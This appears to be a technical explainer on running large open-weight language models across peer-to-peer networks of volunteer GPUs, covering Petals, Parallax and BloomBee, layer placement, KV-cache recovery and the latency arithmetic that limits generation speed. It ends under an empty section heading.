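# Running large AI models on peer-to-peer networks of volunteer GPUs

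## What a peer-to-peer inference network is

A peer-to-peer inference network is a group of computers, owned by many different people, that together run a large AI model and answer users' requests. Inference means running a model after it has been trained. These networks use open-weight models, which means anyone can download the trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Each computer that does some of the work is called a node, and the program that sends a prompt and receives the answer is called a client. Some networks rely on volunteers who lend a graphics card (GPU) for free, while others pay the owners in cash or crypto tokens.

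A company with a datacenter usually provides the hardware for running a large model. When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers already selling access to it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to competing hosts. Peer-to-peer networks try to run such models on gaming cards, laptops and university servers with ordinary internet connections. How well this works depends on how a language model generates text.

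### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which transforms them using its own parameters. The lists passed between layers are called activations. The software uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, then picks one. It runs that token through all the layers to produce the next. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes, and each pass must wait for the previous one to finish because each token depends on those before it.

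The activations are small enough that one layer could conceivably run in Berlin and the next in Toronto. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) puts them at 24 KiB per token for a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. That is 12,288 numbers of two bytes each, which is less data than a small photograph.

The KV cache is much larger. Inside a layer, a step called attention relates the current token to all the earlier ones, using two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each earlier token. Recomputing these lists on each pass would multiply the work, so the software keeps them in GPU memory. Borzunov and colleagues calculate that at GPT-3's dimensions, the cache for a text of 2,048 tokens takes 9.6 GB, more than the memory of a cheap gaming card. Newer designs need far less. Raschka's *LLM Architecture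 Gallery* lists 33 KiB of cache per token for a 2026 successor to Kimi K3. At GPT-3's dimensions, the figure is about 4,600 KiB. Even with the newer design, a text of a million tokens would fill about 35 GB. The cache also sits on the node that computed it, so if an owner switches off a machine in the middle of an answer, that part of the cache is lost.

*PARALLAX* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases of inference, which strain a GPU in different ways. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in a single pass and fills the cache, and the limit is how fast the GPU can calculate. In decoding, the model produces one token per pass. Each pass involves little calculation but a lot of reading from memory, so the limit is memory speed. A lack of computing power therefore seldom stops a home computer from running a large model. *PETALS* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues,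 2022) estimates that a GeForce RTX 3070, a mid-range gaming card, could do the arithmetic for one token of a 176-billion-parameter model in under a second. However, the card doesn't have enough memory to hold the model's parameters.

### The memory sum

That model was BLOOM, which an international research project called BigScience released in 2022. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, its 176 billion parameters take up 352 GB. An RTX 3070 has 8 GB of memory, so BLOOM needs 44 of them. Storing each parameter in fewer bits, which is called quantization, reduces the memory needed. At 8 bits, BLOOM fits on 22 cards, and the loss in quality is hard to detect. Borzunov and colleagues measured an average score of 70.3 on three language tests at 8 bits, against 70.1 at 16.

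Models have since grown faster than gaming cards. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* ranks Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among large open-weight models. Moonshot released its weights in November 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time. Only some are active because the model has a mixture-of-experts design, in which most of each layer consists of alternative blocks called experts. According to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the parent model has 896 experts and uses 16 of them for each token, plus two that always run. This saves a great deal of calculation but no memory, since the next token may need a different 16.

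Willison says the Kimi K3 files total 1.56 TB. They are already heavily compressed, because Moonshot trained the model to work with 4-bit weights. Holding them in the memory of the best consumer cards would take 65 cards with 24 GB each or 49 with 32 GB each. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training. The two models have the same number of parameters, so K3.1 Pro would need the same number of cards if Moonshot kept the 4-bit format.

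| Model and precision | Weights | 8 GB cards | 24 GB cards | 32 GB cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 16 bits | 352 GB | 44 | 15 | 11 |
| BLOOM, 8 bits | 176 GB | 22 | 8 | 6 |
| Kimi K3, 4 bits | 1,560 GB | 195 | 65 | 49 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 4 bits | about 90 GB | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| A 27-billion-parameter model, 4 bits | about 14 GB | 2 | 1 | 1 |

These counts are minimums, because they leave no room for the KV cache and assume that a model can be split anywhere. The usual way to spread a model over the internet is pipeline parallelism, which gives each machine a run of whole consecutive layers. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, so a layer averages about 17 GB. A 24 GB or 32 GB card can hold only one layer, since two would need about 34 GB. A network of single-card machines would therefore need around ninety machines with either card. Engineers can also split individual layers across machines (tensor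 parallelism), but then every machine has to exchange results with the others after each layer. Borzunov and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that this is typically done only within one server or between closely connected chips.

How much someone needs a network depends on which model they want to run, as the table's last two rows show. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 180 billion parameters, about as many as BLOOM, and scores 320 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 341 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. At 4 bits it would fit on four good gaming cards. Raschka's gallery also includes current models with 27 billion parameters, which fit on one such card at 4 bits.

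A lone owner can also use offloading, which keeps the model in ordinary memory or on disk and loads each layer into the GPU when it is needed. Every token requires loading all the layers again. For BLOOM at 8 bits, Borzunov and colleagues calculated in 2022 that this takes at least 5.5 seconds per token from ordinary memory and 22 seconds from a solid-state disk. That can be acceptable for large overnight jobs, which process many texts each time they load a layer, but it is too slow for conversation. A mixture-of-experts model only has to load its active experts. For Kimi K3 that is roughly 52 GB per token, but the owner would still need 1.56 TB of ordinary memory to hold the model.

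### Three ways to share the hardware

A *split-model network* divides one model among its nodes. The best-known example is Petals, built by Borzunov and colleagues. Each node holds some consecutive layers. The client finds a chain of nodes that together hold the whole model, then sends activations through it for every token. This lets people use models too large for their own GPUs, but each token's activations have to cross the internet several times.

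A *whole-model network* sends each request to a single node that holds the complete model. Darkbloom, a paid service from the company Eigen Labs, does this with privately owned Apple computers, in which the processor and graphics unit share one large pool of memory. Once the prompt has arrived, tokens are generated as fast as that machine can run the model. However, the model has to fit on one machine, which limits its size. Darkbloom's *A new topology for private inference* lists models with 14 to 22 GB of weights, and the files of Kimi K3 are about seventy times larger than the biggest of these.

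A *GPU rental marketplace* such as Vast.ai rents out machines from many owners and lets the renter choose the software. The renter might run a language model, train one, or render a film. The marketplace is not strictly an inference network, because it supplies only the computer and the renter has to set up any inference software. It is still relevant because it draws on much the same pool of privately owned GPUs, and because a renter can build an inference service on it.

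Some software belongs to both of the first two categories. *Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) describes a program that runs a model on the user's own machine if it fits, passes the request to another node that already has the model loaded, or splits the model by layers when no single machine can hold it. Its catalogue includes models with half a billion to 235 billion parameters.

### What "decentralized" can mean

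Nearly all of these projects call themselves decentralized. The word may describe who owns the hardware, who coordinates the work, or who can stop the service. A network can be decentralized in one of these respects but not the others.

Darkbloom runs on Macs that belong to many people, but Eigen Labs sets the terms, pays the owners, and runs the coordinator that matches requests to machines. If the company switched off the coordinator, the service would stop even though the Macs were still available. Petals has no central coordinator. Its nodes announce which model layers they hold in a distributed hash table, a directory that the participants maintain jointly, and clients choose their own route through the nodes. Mesh LLM also has no central server, though the project runs two relays for machines that cannot reach each other directly. Losing the relays would cut off only some users.

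Decentralized coordination also does not guarantee that many people own the GPUs. One owner could hold most of them even if the network runs on an open protocol with no company behind it. A split-model network can also stop without anyone deciding to stop it. If every node holding layers 40 to 50 goes offline for the night, the model cannot run until other nodes take over those layers.

The model's developer also has limited control over how it is used. Willison points out that Moonshot's Kimi K3 licence requires a separate agreement from any business that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. Moonshot therefore has a legal claim on a large commercial coordinator, but little practical control over hobbyists who have already downloaded the files.

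### From SETI@home to paid inference

Volunteers were lending their idle computers to research projects before large AI models existed. SETI@home, which the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 1999, used them to search radio telescope recordings for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. Folding@home, which began at Stanford in 2000, used them to simulate how proteins fold. Tong and colleagues cite SETI@home as an early demonstration of what pooled personal devices can do.

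SETI@home's work was somewhat easier to distribute than inference is. The project could cut its recordings into independent packets. A volunteer's computer could take days over a packet, and if it never reported back, the project sent the packet to someone else. Chatbot users won't wait days for a reply, and the work of producing one doesn't divide into independent packets, because each token depends on the one before it. Whole-model networks recover some of SETI@home's simplicity by treating each request as a packet, but split-model networks can't do this.

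Researchers at institutions including HSE University, Yandex, Hugging Face and the University of Washington introduced Petals in 2022, a few months after BLOOM. It relied on volunteers to supply GPUs. Borzunov and colleagues recognized that demand might exceed supply, because anyone could use the network without contributing a GPU. They proposed giving contributors points to spend on faster service, but left the scheme for later. They also foresaw that rewards would give node operators a reason to return made-up results and collect points without doing the calculation.

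Payment became more common in the networks of 2025 and 2026. Chutes, which runs open-weight models on the blockchain network Bittensor, rewards its GPU operators in tokens, and Darkbloom pays Mac owners for staying online and for the requests they serve. Work on volunteer networks has also continued. In 2025, Tong and colleagues tested Parallax, a system from the company Gradient that splits a model across machines, on volunteers' computers with models of up to tens of billions of parameters. Mesh LLM opened a public mesh that anyone can join.

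### Customer checks without a cloud provider

A know-your-customer (KYC) check requires a business to establish who its customer is, before or while serving them. Banks have long used these checks to catch money laundering. Governments and researchers have proposed them for cloud companies that rent out AI chips, so that the companies would know who is using large amounts of computing power and could refuse dangerous customers. The checks depend on a provider that has an account to inspect, a payment to trace and the ability to cut off service. Darkbloom has a company in roughly that position, whether or not the law counts it as a cloud provider. Petals has no such company, because its client picks a chain of strangers' machines, each owner runs only a fraction of the model, and none of them has a customer relationship with the user. This is why people who work on AI oversight are interested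 in these networks. How much the networks weaken oversight depends on their performance. A network that can manage only a slow conversation with a mid-sized model hides little from regulators, especially since a model of 27 billion parameters already runs on a single gaming card at home, without a cloud provider.

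## How a model is split across strangers' machines

Petals splits BLOOM's 70 layers across machines that belong to strangers, any of whom may switch theirs off before an answer is complete. It has to find a chain of working machines that covers the whole model, and repair the chain when one drops out. It also has to make sure that every layer stays on at least one machine.

### One request through Petals

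The user's computer runs the client, which does the first and last steps of each pass. The client stores the embeddings, a table with one vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the vocabulary. It splits the question into tokens and looks up their vectors, which are the input to the first layer. When the last layer's output comes back, the client uses the embeddings again to compute the probability of each token coming next. BLOOM's embeddings have 3.6 billion parameters, about 2% of the model. In their 2022 paper, Borzunov and colleagues say the client needs 12 GB of ordinary memory and no GPU for simple text generation, so a good laptop is enough.

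All 70 layers run on other machines, so the client has to find out which nodes hold which layers. It checks the distributed hash table, whose entries are spread across the nodes. Looking up layer 41, for example, returns the nodes that hold it and the speed each has announced. Petals builds this table with Hivemind, an open-source library.

Nodes need a way to find where an entry is stored without an index. *Kademlia*, by Maymounkov and Mazières, describes the method Petals uses. Every node has a long random ID, and a formula turns every key into a number of the same length. To get the distance between two numbers, a node compares their binary digits and writes a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they match. The distance between 1011 and 1001 is 0010, or 2, while the distance between 1011 and 0011 is 1000, or 8. The nodes whose IDs are closest to a key store its entry. Each node keeps a few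 addresses at every distance. To find an entry, it contacts the node closest to the key among its saved addresses, and that node supplies the address of a closer one. Each step roughly halves the number of nodes left to search, so a search in a network of 1,000 nodes takes about ten steps.

A node that loses power can't delete its own entries, so every entry expires after a set time unless the node renews it. In the example in Hivemind's documentation, that time is ten minutes. According to the same documentation, a lookup over the internet can take hundreds of milliseconds or even seconds, which is too slow to repeat for every token. The Petals client therefore keeps its own map of the network and updates it in the background.

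The client uses this map to find the fastest chain. It estimates the time each node would add by multiplying the node's calculation time per layer by the number of layers it would run, then adding the network delay to that node. Nodes announce their own calculation speed, and the client measures the delay by timing the reply to a short test message (a ping). The fastest chain is the path from the first layer to the last with the lowest total time. The 2022 version of Petals searched for it by extending several promising partial chains at once. By 2023 Borzunov and colleagues had switched to D* Lite, an algorithm from robotics that repairs an existing route when the map changes instead of planning a new one. A chain doesn't have to use every layer a node holds. If one node covers layers up to 14 and the next holds 10 to 19, the client can ask the second node to run only 15 to 19.

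These estimates leave out the delay between nodes, because the client can time only its own connection to each node. Two nodes that are each 20 ms from the client could be in the same building or 40 ms apart, and the client's measurements would be the same. This makes no difference in the basic form of the algorithm, where each node returns its output to the client, which forwards it to the next node. In practice, it is faster for a node to send its output directly to the next node and a copy to the client at the same time, but the delay between nodes then affects the speed.

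Once the chain is ready, the client sends the vectors for the whole question to the first node. That node runs them through its layers, stores the keys and values in its KV cache, and passes the results on. After the last node finishes, the client computes the probabilities for the next token and picks one. From then on, only one vector per token travels down the chain. Petals also converts the vector's numbers from 16 to 8 bits before sending it, which halves the data. Because the client picks the tokens, the user can choose the method, such as always taking the most likely token or choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities.

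### When a node disappears

When a node leaves in the middle of an answer, its KV cache is lost. The simplest remedy is to start again with a different chain. This works for short answers from a few reliable machines, but the chance of finishing falls quickly as answers get longer and chains include more machines. Generating 1,024 tokens through four stages takes 4,096 transfers between machines. If one transfer in a thousand fails, an attempt has less than a 2% chance of finishing.

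Another remedy is to do without the KV cache. The client would send the whole text so far through the chain for every new token, so a failure would lose only the current step. But for a text of 1,000 tokens, each hop would carry about 500,000 vectors (1 + 2 + ... + 1,000) instead of 1,000. At GPT-3's dimensions, that is about 12 GB rather than 25 MB. The nodes would also repeat nearly all of their calculations for every token.

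Petals avoids both problems by keeping two caches. Each node stores the keys and values for its own layers, as usual, while the client stores a copy of every input sent to each stage. If a node vanishes, the client removes it from its map and looks for another node with the missing layers. It sends the replacement all the stored inputs for that stage in one batch. The new node runs them through its layers to recreate the same keys and values, and generation continues from the token where it stopped. The other nodes keep their caches and don't repeat any work. If no single node holds all the missing layers, the client uses several, and each one's outputs become the input history for the next.

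The client's copies take up little space by comparison. The client stores one vector per token for each stage, while the node stores a key and a value per token for each layer. In a model like GPT-3, where keys and values are as long as the client's vectors, a node with four layers stores eight times as much as the client does for that stage.

Borzunov and colleagues tested the three methods on a small version of BLOOM, with simulated failures. At one failure per thousand transfers and 1,024 tokens, their method lost about a quarter of its speed, restarting lost 97%, and working without a cache was slow whether or not anything failed. Their method works only if another node holds the same layers, and it can't recover an answer if the client's computer crashes, because the inputs are stored only there.

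Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) discuss the problem more generally in *An Open, Decentralized, and Scalable Framework for Large Language Model Inference*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. They list three ways to handle the cache: keep the request on the same nodes, transfer the cache to a new node, or rebuild it there. They recommend staying on the same nodes where possible and reassigning work cautiously. Transfer requires the old node to be still running, so it suits a planned departure better than a power cut. Rebuilding, which Petals does, works in both cases and moves less data than a transfer, but the replacement node has to redo the calculation. The draft leaves the protocol to later documents, so it does not yet give different networks a common way to work together.

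### How a node chooses its layers

Recovery only works if the network has spare copies of every layer. In Petals, each node chooses for itself the layers where it would help most. It first measures the speed of its internet connection and its GPU, both in tokens per second, and takes the lower figure as its speed. It then reads the distributed hash table and, for each layer, adds up the speeds of all the nodes holding or loading it. Every token has to pass through every layer, so the layer with the lowest total limits the whole network. The new node takes a run of consecutive layers that includes this bottleneck. If several runs do, it compares their next-weakest layers, and so on.

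A model might have six layers with total speeds of 90, 40, 70, 40, 60 and 80 tokens per second. A new node has a speed of 30 and room for two layers. Layers 2 and 4 are the bottlenecks, and the slowest neighbour of either is layer 5, so the node loads layers 4 and 5. The totals are now 90, 40, 70, 70, 90 and 80. The network is no faster, because layer 2 still limits it to 40. But if an identical node joins next, it will load layers 2 and 3, and the limit will rise to 70.

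This rule is greedy, meaning each node makes the best choice available at that moment without planning ahead. Borzunov and colleagues found the best possible assignment by trying every combination, and the greedy rule usually reached 90% to 100% of that assignment's throughput.

Departures are harder to handle, because they can leave a gap that no new node fills. Nodes therefore check periodically whether they should move. A node that finds a better position first simulates how the others would respond, and it moves only if total throughput would end up at least 20% higher. The threshold limits unnecessary moves, because loading new layers takes minutes and a node that drops its old layers also drops the KV caches of anyone using them. With a threshold of 1%, nodes moved too often.

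To test the scheme, the researchers simulated 206 nodes that came and went in a daily cycle, with 100 to 110 online at the peak and 15 to 25 at the lowest point. The model had 70 layers, and each node could hold one to ten of them. At the lowest point the nodes had room for only about 80 to 140 layers in total, so a poor arrangement could easily leave a gap. When nodes picked their layers at random, the network had no complete chain most of the time. When nodes chose carefully on joining but never moved afterwards, throughput was reasonable while nodes were joining but fell quickly once they began to leave. With the full scheme, the network always had a complete chain, and throughput mostly stayed within 10% to 15% of the theoretical best. The simulation used invented speeds and no GPUs, so it tests the placement rule rather than a working network. The rule also depends on nodes announcing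 their speeds honestly.

### Fitting more layers on each node

The length of a chain depends on how many layers fit on one card. Storing BLOOM's weights at 8 bits instead of 16 cuts the minimum number of nodes with 8 GB cards from 44 to 22. Petals rounds most values to 8 bits but keeps the unusually large ones, about 0.1% of the total, at 16 bits because rounding them would do the most damage.

Halving the number of nodes halves the number of hops and leaves fewer machines that can fail. If each node has a 1% chance of leaving during an answer, the chance that all of them stay is 64% with 44 nodes and 80% with 22.

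The actual saving is larger because Petals nodes hold whole layers. One BLOOM layer takes about 4.9 GB at 16 bits, so an 8 GB card holds only one and the chain needs 70 nodes. At 8 bits, a layer takes about 2.5 GB, so three fit on a card, with very little space left for the KV cache, and the chain needs 24 nodes.

### Parallax plans the whole network

Petals' placement rule ignores geography. If the bottleneck is at layer 20, a new node in Toronto will take layer 20 even if the nodes on either side of it are in Berlin. The client then looks for the fastest route, but it can't fix a placement that forces every route across the Atlantic. Tong and colleagues criticize Petals for having no overall plan, which they say leaves some GPUs underused and lets the slowest participants slow everyone down. Their system, Parallax, plans in two phases.

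The first phase assigns the model's layers to GPUs. It works within one region at a time so that no copy of the model spans two regions. The drawback is that a region with too little memory for the whole model can't host a copy. Within each region, the first phase tries to use as few stages as possible, because sending data between machines can take much longer than the computation on either one.

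There is a trade-off between having more copies, which serve more people at once, and having shorter chains, which serve each person faster. Parallax scores each option with this formula:

Z(k) = k^α / (T + (s/k) × r)

Here k is the number of complete copies, s is the smallest total number of stages that k copies need, T is the calculation time for one pass, and r is the average delay per hop. The operator sets α according to how much they value additional copies. Suppose T is 100 ms, r is 20 ms, and one copy needs four stages while two copies need ten in total. With α at 1, one copy scores 1/180 and two score 2/200, so Parallax makes two. With α at 0.1, two copies score only about 1.07/200, so Parallax makes one.

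Parallax then redistributes the layers among the GPUs in a chain in proportion to their speed, up to the limit of each card's memory. Tong and colleagues call this water-filling because it resembles pouring water into containers of different sizes.

The second phase runs for every request. Every one or two seconds, each GPU publishes to a distributed hash table how long it takes to process a layer and the delay between it and other GPUs. A Petals client lacks this information. Parallax goes through the model layer by layer and records the fastest route to each GPU that holds the current layer. A route's time is its time up to the previous layer, plus the delay between the previous GPU and this one, plus the time to process the current layer. After the last layer, Parallax picks the fastest complete route. The route can combine parts of different copies of the model, as long as it covers every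 layer once and in order. The chosen GPUs immediately publish their new, slower timings, which steers the next request towards less busy machines.

Much like Petals, Parallax gives a new GPU a run of layers that starts at the bottleneck. It repeats the first phase only if some layer has no GPU or the load has become too uneven. When a GPU leaves, its timings expire and later requests avoid it. Tong and colleagues don't describe anything like Petals' client-side cache, which lets a request recover if it was already using the GPU that left.

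### Five cards and 80 layers

An invented example shows how much placement matters. Five people with cards of different sizes want to run an 80-layer model. Card A processes four layers per millisecond, B and C two each, and D and E one each.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Calculation per token | Slowest card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most layers it can hold | 30 | 30 | 24 | 16 | 16 | | |
| Layers per millisecond | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | | |
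| Even split | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 52 ms | 16 ms |
| Split by speed and memory | 30 | 17 | 17 | 8 | 8 | 40.5 ms | 8.5 ms |
| Three cards only | 30 | 26 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 32.5 ms | 13 ms |

The even split fits, since D and E can hold exactly 16 layers each. But D and E each take 16 ms to run their share, while A finishes in 4 ms and then sits idle. Dividing the layers strictly in proportion to speed would give A 32, two more than it can hold. Parallax's water-filling rule fills A to its limit of 30 and divides the other 50 among the remaining cards by speed. After rounding, B and C get 17 each, and D and E get 8 each.

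For one user, this cuts the calculation time per token by about a fifth. The benefit is greater when many requests move through the chain at once, because the slowest card then limits how often a token can leave the chain. That interval falls from 16 ms to 8.5 ms, so total throughput nearly doubles.

A, B and C together have room for 84 layers, so the chain doesn't need D and E. Leaving them out reduces the calculation time again and removes two transfers. If each transfer takes 30 ms, that saves 60 ms per token, far more than the 11.5 ms gained by rebalancing all five cards. Parallax's first phase would choose these three cards because it minimizes the number of stages. However, the slowest card in the three-card chain takes 13 ms, so the chain can serve fewer people at once if the network connections are fast enough to keep up. D and E are left free, but together they can hold only 32 layers,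 so a second copy of the model would need more cards.

### BloomBee and the cost of communication

A central question in BloomBee, an extension of Petals, is whether to drop a node. In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) explain that they designed it after finding that communication took 57% of the time with three machines spread over three US states, compared with 18% in a datacenter. BloomBee is meant for large jobs that nobody is waiting for, such as processing a collection of documents, so they optimize for total throughput rather than how quickly one user gets a reply.

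BloomBee's planner takes the nodes in order and considers every way of dividing the layers among them. For each node, it adds the calculation time to the time needed to send the results onward, using speeds it has measured beforehand. It can assign a node zero layers, which removes the node and its network hop from the chain. A volunteer with a good GPU but a poor internet connection may therefore be assigned no layers. For eight nodes and 80 layers, the planner finds the best division in under a millisecond.

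To shorten the chain further, BloomBee can move part of the KV cache from the GPU to the node's ordinary memory. This slows the attention step but frees GPU memory for more layers. The cache grows with the length of the texts and the number being processed together, so for large jobs it can be worth moving all of it. In one test with a 30-billion-parameter model, this let the model run on two GPUs instead of three.

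BloomBee is also designed to keep the GPUs busy while data is in transit. If a job of 32 texts moves through four nodes as one block, three of the nodes are always idle. BloomBee can divide the job into smaller groups, so that a node starts on the next group while the previous group's results are still being sent. With eight groups and four nodes of equal speed, the job takes eleven rounds, and each node works in eight of them. This doesn't help with a single conversation, because each token depends on the one before it.

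The last part of the design shrinks the data sent between machines. Petals rounds activations to 8 bits before sending them, and Borzunov and colleagues found no noticeable loss of quality. Chen and colleagues chose lossless compression, because some activations are unusually large and rounding can reduce accuracy. An activation takes two bytes. The first contains the sign, the rough size and the leading digits, and tends to repeat from one number to the next, while the second looks almost random. BloomBee groups all the first bytes together so that a standard compression program can find more repetition. This reduced activations from a 13-billion-parameter model to 46% of their original size. In a working chain with the 30-billion-parameter model, it reduced the data only to 75%, from 416 KB per hop to 313 KB. BloomBee switches compression off when the connection is fast enough that it wouldn't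 help. It also switches off speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead, when the connection is too slow, because the guesses add to the data sent on every hop.

### What still needs a central party

Petals needs no central scheduler, but it still depends on particular machines and organizations for other things.

A new node can't read the distributed hash table until it has the address of a node already on the network. Petals' *Launch your own swarm*, a 2023 guide to setting up a private network, recommends keeping a few machines online permanently to provide one. They don't need GPUs, and new nodes can join as long as one of them is running. For the public network, the Petals source code includes a list of these bootstrap servers, with addresses on the project's domain. If they all went down, nodes already connected would still have each other's addresses,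 but new nodes would need to get one some other way. New nodes also have to find a first neighbour on networks that replace the shared table with gossip, such as Mesh LLM. McKelvey explains that Mesh LLM nodes send their neighbours a list of the models and GPUs they have, and the neighbours pass it on.

Many home computers also can't accept incoming connections, because they sit behind a firewall or a router that shares one internet address among several devices. When Borzunov and colleagues ran BLOOM on 14 machines in Europe and North America, four were behind firewalls. Petals uses the workaround described in libp2p's *Circuit Relay*. The home computer opens a connection to a publicly reachable machine, the relay, and keeps it open so that other nodes can send data through it. Petals' bootstrap servers can double as relays, and Mesh LLM has two relays that do the same job.

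Petals also uses a central service that it can run without. When a node joins the public network, the Petals software uses a project website to check whether the node is reachable from outside, and it keeps trying for up to seven minutes. It does this because unreachable nodes cause trouble for clients, which repeatedly try to contact them. According to the developers' notes in the Petals code, if the website is down, the node joins without the check.

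The later designs rely more on central planning. Parallax's first phase needs information about every GPU in a region, and BloomBee's planner needs measured speeds for every node and connection. One machine could compute the plan for everyone, or many could compute it from identical data, but either way the nodes have to follow the same plan. The calculation itself is no obstacle, since Parallax's first phase takes less than 10 ms for 256 GPUs. Petals avoids the need for a shared plan by accepting a somewhat worse arrangement.

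Petals nodes download their layers from Hugging Face, a company that hosts model files. This is straightforward for BLOOM, but Meta put conditions on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model that Petals also supports. According to Petals' *Run large language models at home, BitTorrent-style*, anyone who wants to host part of Llama 2 must first request access from Meta and then give the software a Hugging Face access token. People who don't want to install anything can use the project's chat website. A single web server runs the client for every visitor to the site, so all their prompts pass through one machine before reaching the volunteers' nodes.

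## What the arithmetic of network delay allows

The time a split model needs to produce one token has three parts: the calculation on each node, the delay on each hop, and the time it takes to feed the data into each connection. For a chain of n nodes with similar connections, the total is

T = (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ) + (n + 1) × (t + D / S)

C₁ to Cₙ are the nodes' calculation times, t is the one-way delay of a hop, D is the amount of data per token, and S is the bandwidth. There are n + 1 hops because the data goes from the client to the first node, along the chain, and from the last node back to the client. If the connections differ, each one's delay and sending time are added separately. Chen and colleagues also add delay and sending time for each hop in BloomBee's planner.

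### Delay outweighs data

For a single user, D is small. At GPT-3's dimensions, one token's activations take 24 KiB. A 100 Mbit/s connection sends that in about 2 ms, and a slow home upload of 20 Mbit/s takes about 10 ms. The delay between distant cities can easily be 50 ms each way, for a round-trip time (RTT) of 100 ms, and extra bandwidth does not shorten it. When Borzunov and colleagues cut the bandwidth between three Petals nodes from 1 Gbit/s to 100 Mbit/s, Llama 2 still ran at 2.29 tokens per second.

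Bandwidth matters more for the prompt, because the client sends all its tokens at once. At GPT-3's dimensions, a 1,000-token prompt requires sending about 25 MB, which takes 2 seconds per hop at 100 Mbit/s and 10 seconds at 20 Mbit/s. The user waits for this transfer only once, but the network delay recurs with every generated token.

Even with infinitely fast GPUs and unlimited bandwidth, network delay would limit how fast the model generates tokens. With three nodes and 50 ms per hop, each token needs four hops, or 200 ms, so the limit is 5 tokens per second. With twelve nodes, each token needs thirteen hops, or 650 ms, and the limit falls to about 1.5 tokens per second.

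| Nodes | Trips per token | Ceiling at 10 ms per hop | At 25 ms | At 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 25 tokens/s | 10 | 5 |
| 6 | 7 | 14 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| 12 | 13 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 24 (BLOOM at 8 bits on 8 GB cards) | 25 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 93 (Kimi K3, one layer per card) | 94 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Prime Intellect, a company that builds decentralized AI systems, makes a similar calculation in *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025). Assuming 100 ms per hop, even two nodes can generate at most 5 tokens per second. The company compares this with a theoretical limit of 121 tokens per second for a 13-billion-parameter model on one H100, a datacenter GPU.

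The route that traffic takes can affect delay more than the distance between the computers. Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, kept the first and last layers of a 7-billion-parameter model on a local GPU and ran the rest on GPUs in Texas rented from two providers. One provider connected directly, with an RTT of 80 to 100 ms, and the system produced about 11 tokens per second. The other, Vast.ai, sent all traffic through proxy servers in Virginia, which raised the RTT to between 200 and 400 ms, and the system produced 1.2 tokens per second. The relays that Petals uses to reach computers behind firewalls can lengthen a route in the same way.

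### Checking the formula against Petals

Borzunov and colleagues ran Llama 2 on three nodes and added artificial delay to the connections. Raising the round-trip time from under 5 ms to 100 ms cut the speed from 2.29 to 1.57 tokens per second, so each token took 0.64 seconds instead of 0.44. The extra 0.20 seconds matches four one-way trips of 50 ms each. The same change added 0.21 seconds per token for BLOOM on three larger GPUs.

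The formula fits a longer chain less well. With BLOOM on twelve nodes, the speed fell from 1.24 to 0.57 tokens per second, so each token took 0.95 seconds longer. Thirteen trips of 50 ms would add only 0.65 seconds. If every node returned its output to the client for forwarding, 24 trips would add 1.2 seconds.

A mixture of the two routes could explain the result. If about six of the eleven transfers between nodes went through the client, there would be nineteen trips, which would add 0.95 seconds. But the three-node results fit direct transfer, since sending everything through the client would have added 0.30 seconds, so the twelve-node chain would have had to route data differently. The twelve nodes were also virtual machines sharing a few GPUs, but that would slow the runs both with and without added delay, so it doesn't obviously explain the difference between them.

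Queues or extra exchanges of messages may also have added time. In another test, ten clients used a ten-node chain at once, and the same rise in RTT added about 2 seconds per token. Even sending everything through the client would account for only half of that. In all these cases the network was slower than the formula predicts, so the ceiling on speed still holds.

Cunningham's measurements test the formula on a real internet connection. With an RTT of about 78 ms to a rented A100, each token took 120.2 ms, of which the network accounted for 77.4 ms. Calculation and packing the data took the remaining 43 ms. If those 43 ms stayed the same, the system would produce about 16 tokens per second at an RTT of 20 ms and about 5 at 150 ms.

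### Why tensor parallelism fails over the internet

Tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across machines, needs far more network trips than a pipeline. *SiFAR* (2026) describes an exchange of results, called an all-reduce, after each of the two main parts of every layer, attention and the feed-forward network.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, has 78 layers. At two exchanges per layer, each token would need 156 exchanges, which would take 7.8 seconds at 50 ms each. A pipeline of six nodes would spend 0.35 seconds per token on delay. *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026) explains that each pipeline stage sends its activations only to the next stage, so communication occurs once per stage rather than twice per layer.

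In tests of tensor parallelism on small devices, *TPI-LLM* (2024) found that extra bandwidth barely reduced the time per token because the delay of each link was the bottleneck. Short cables remove this bottleneck. *GLM 5.2 on 4x GB10s*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes four desktop machines, connected directly by 200-gigabit cables, that ran GLM-5.2 with tensor parallelism at 19 to 20 tokens per second.

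### More users, but no faster answers

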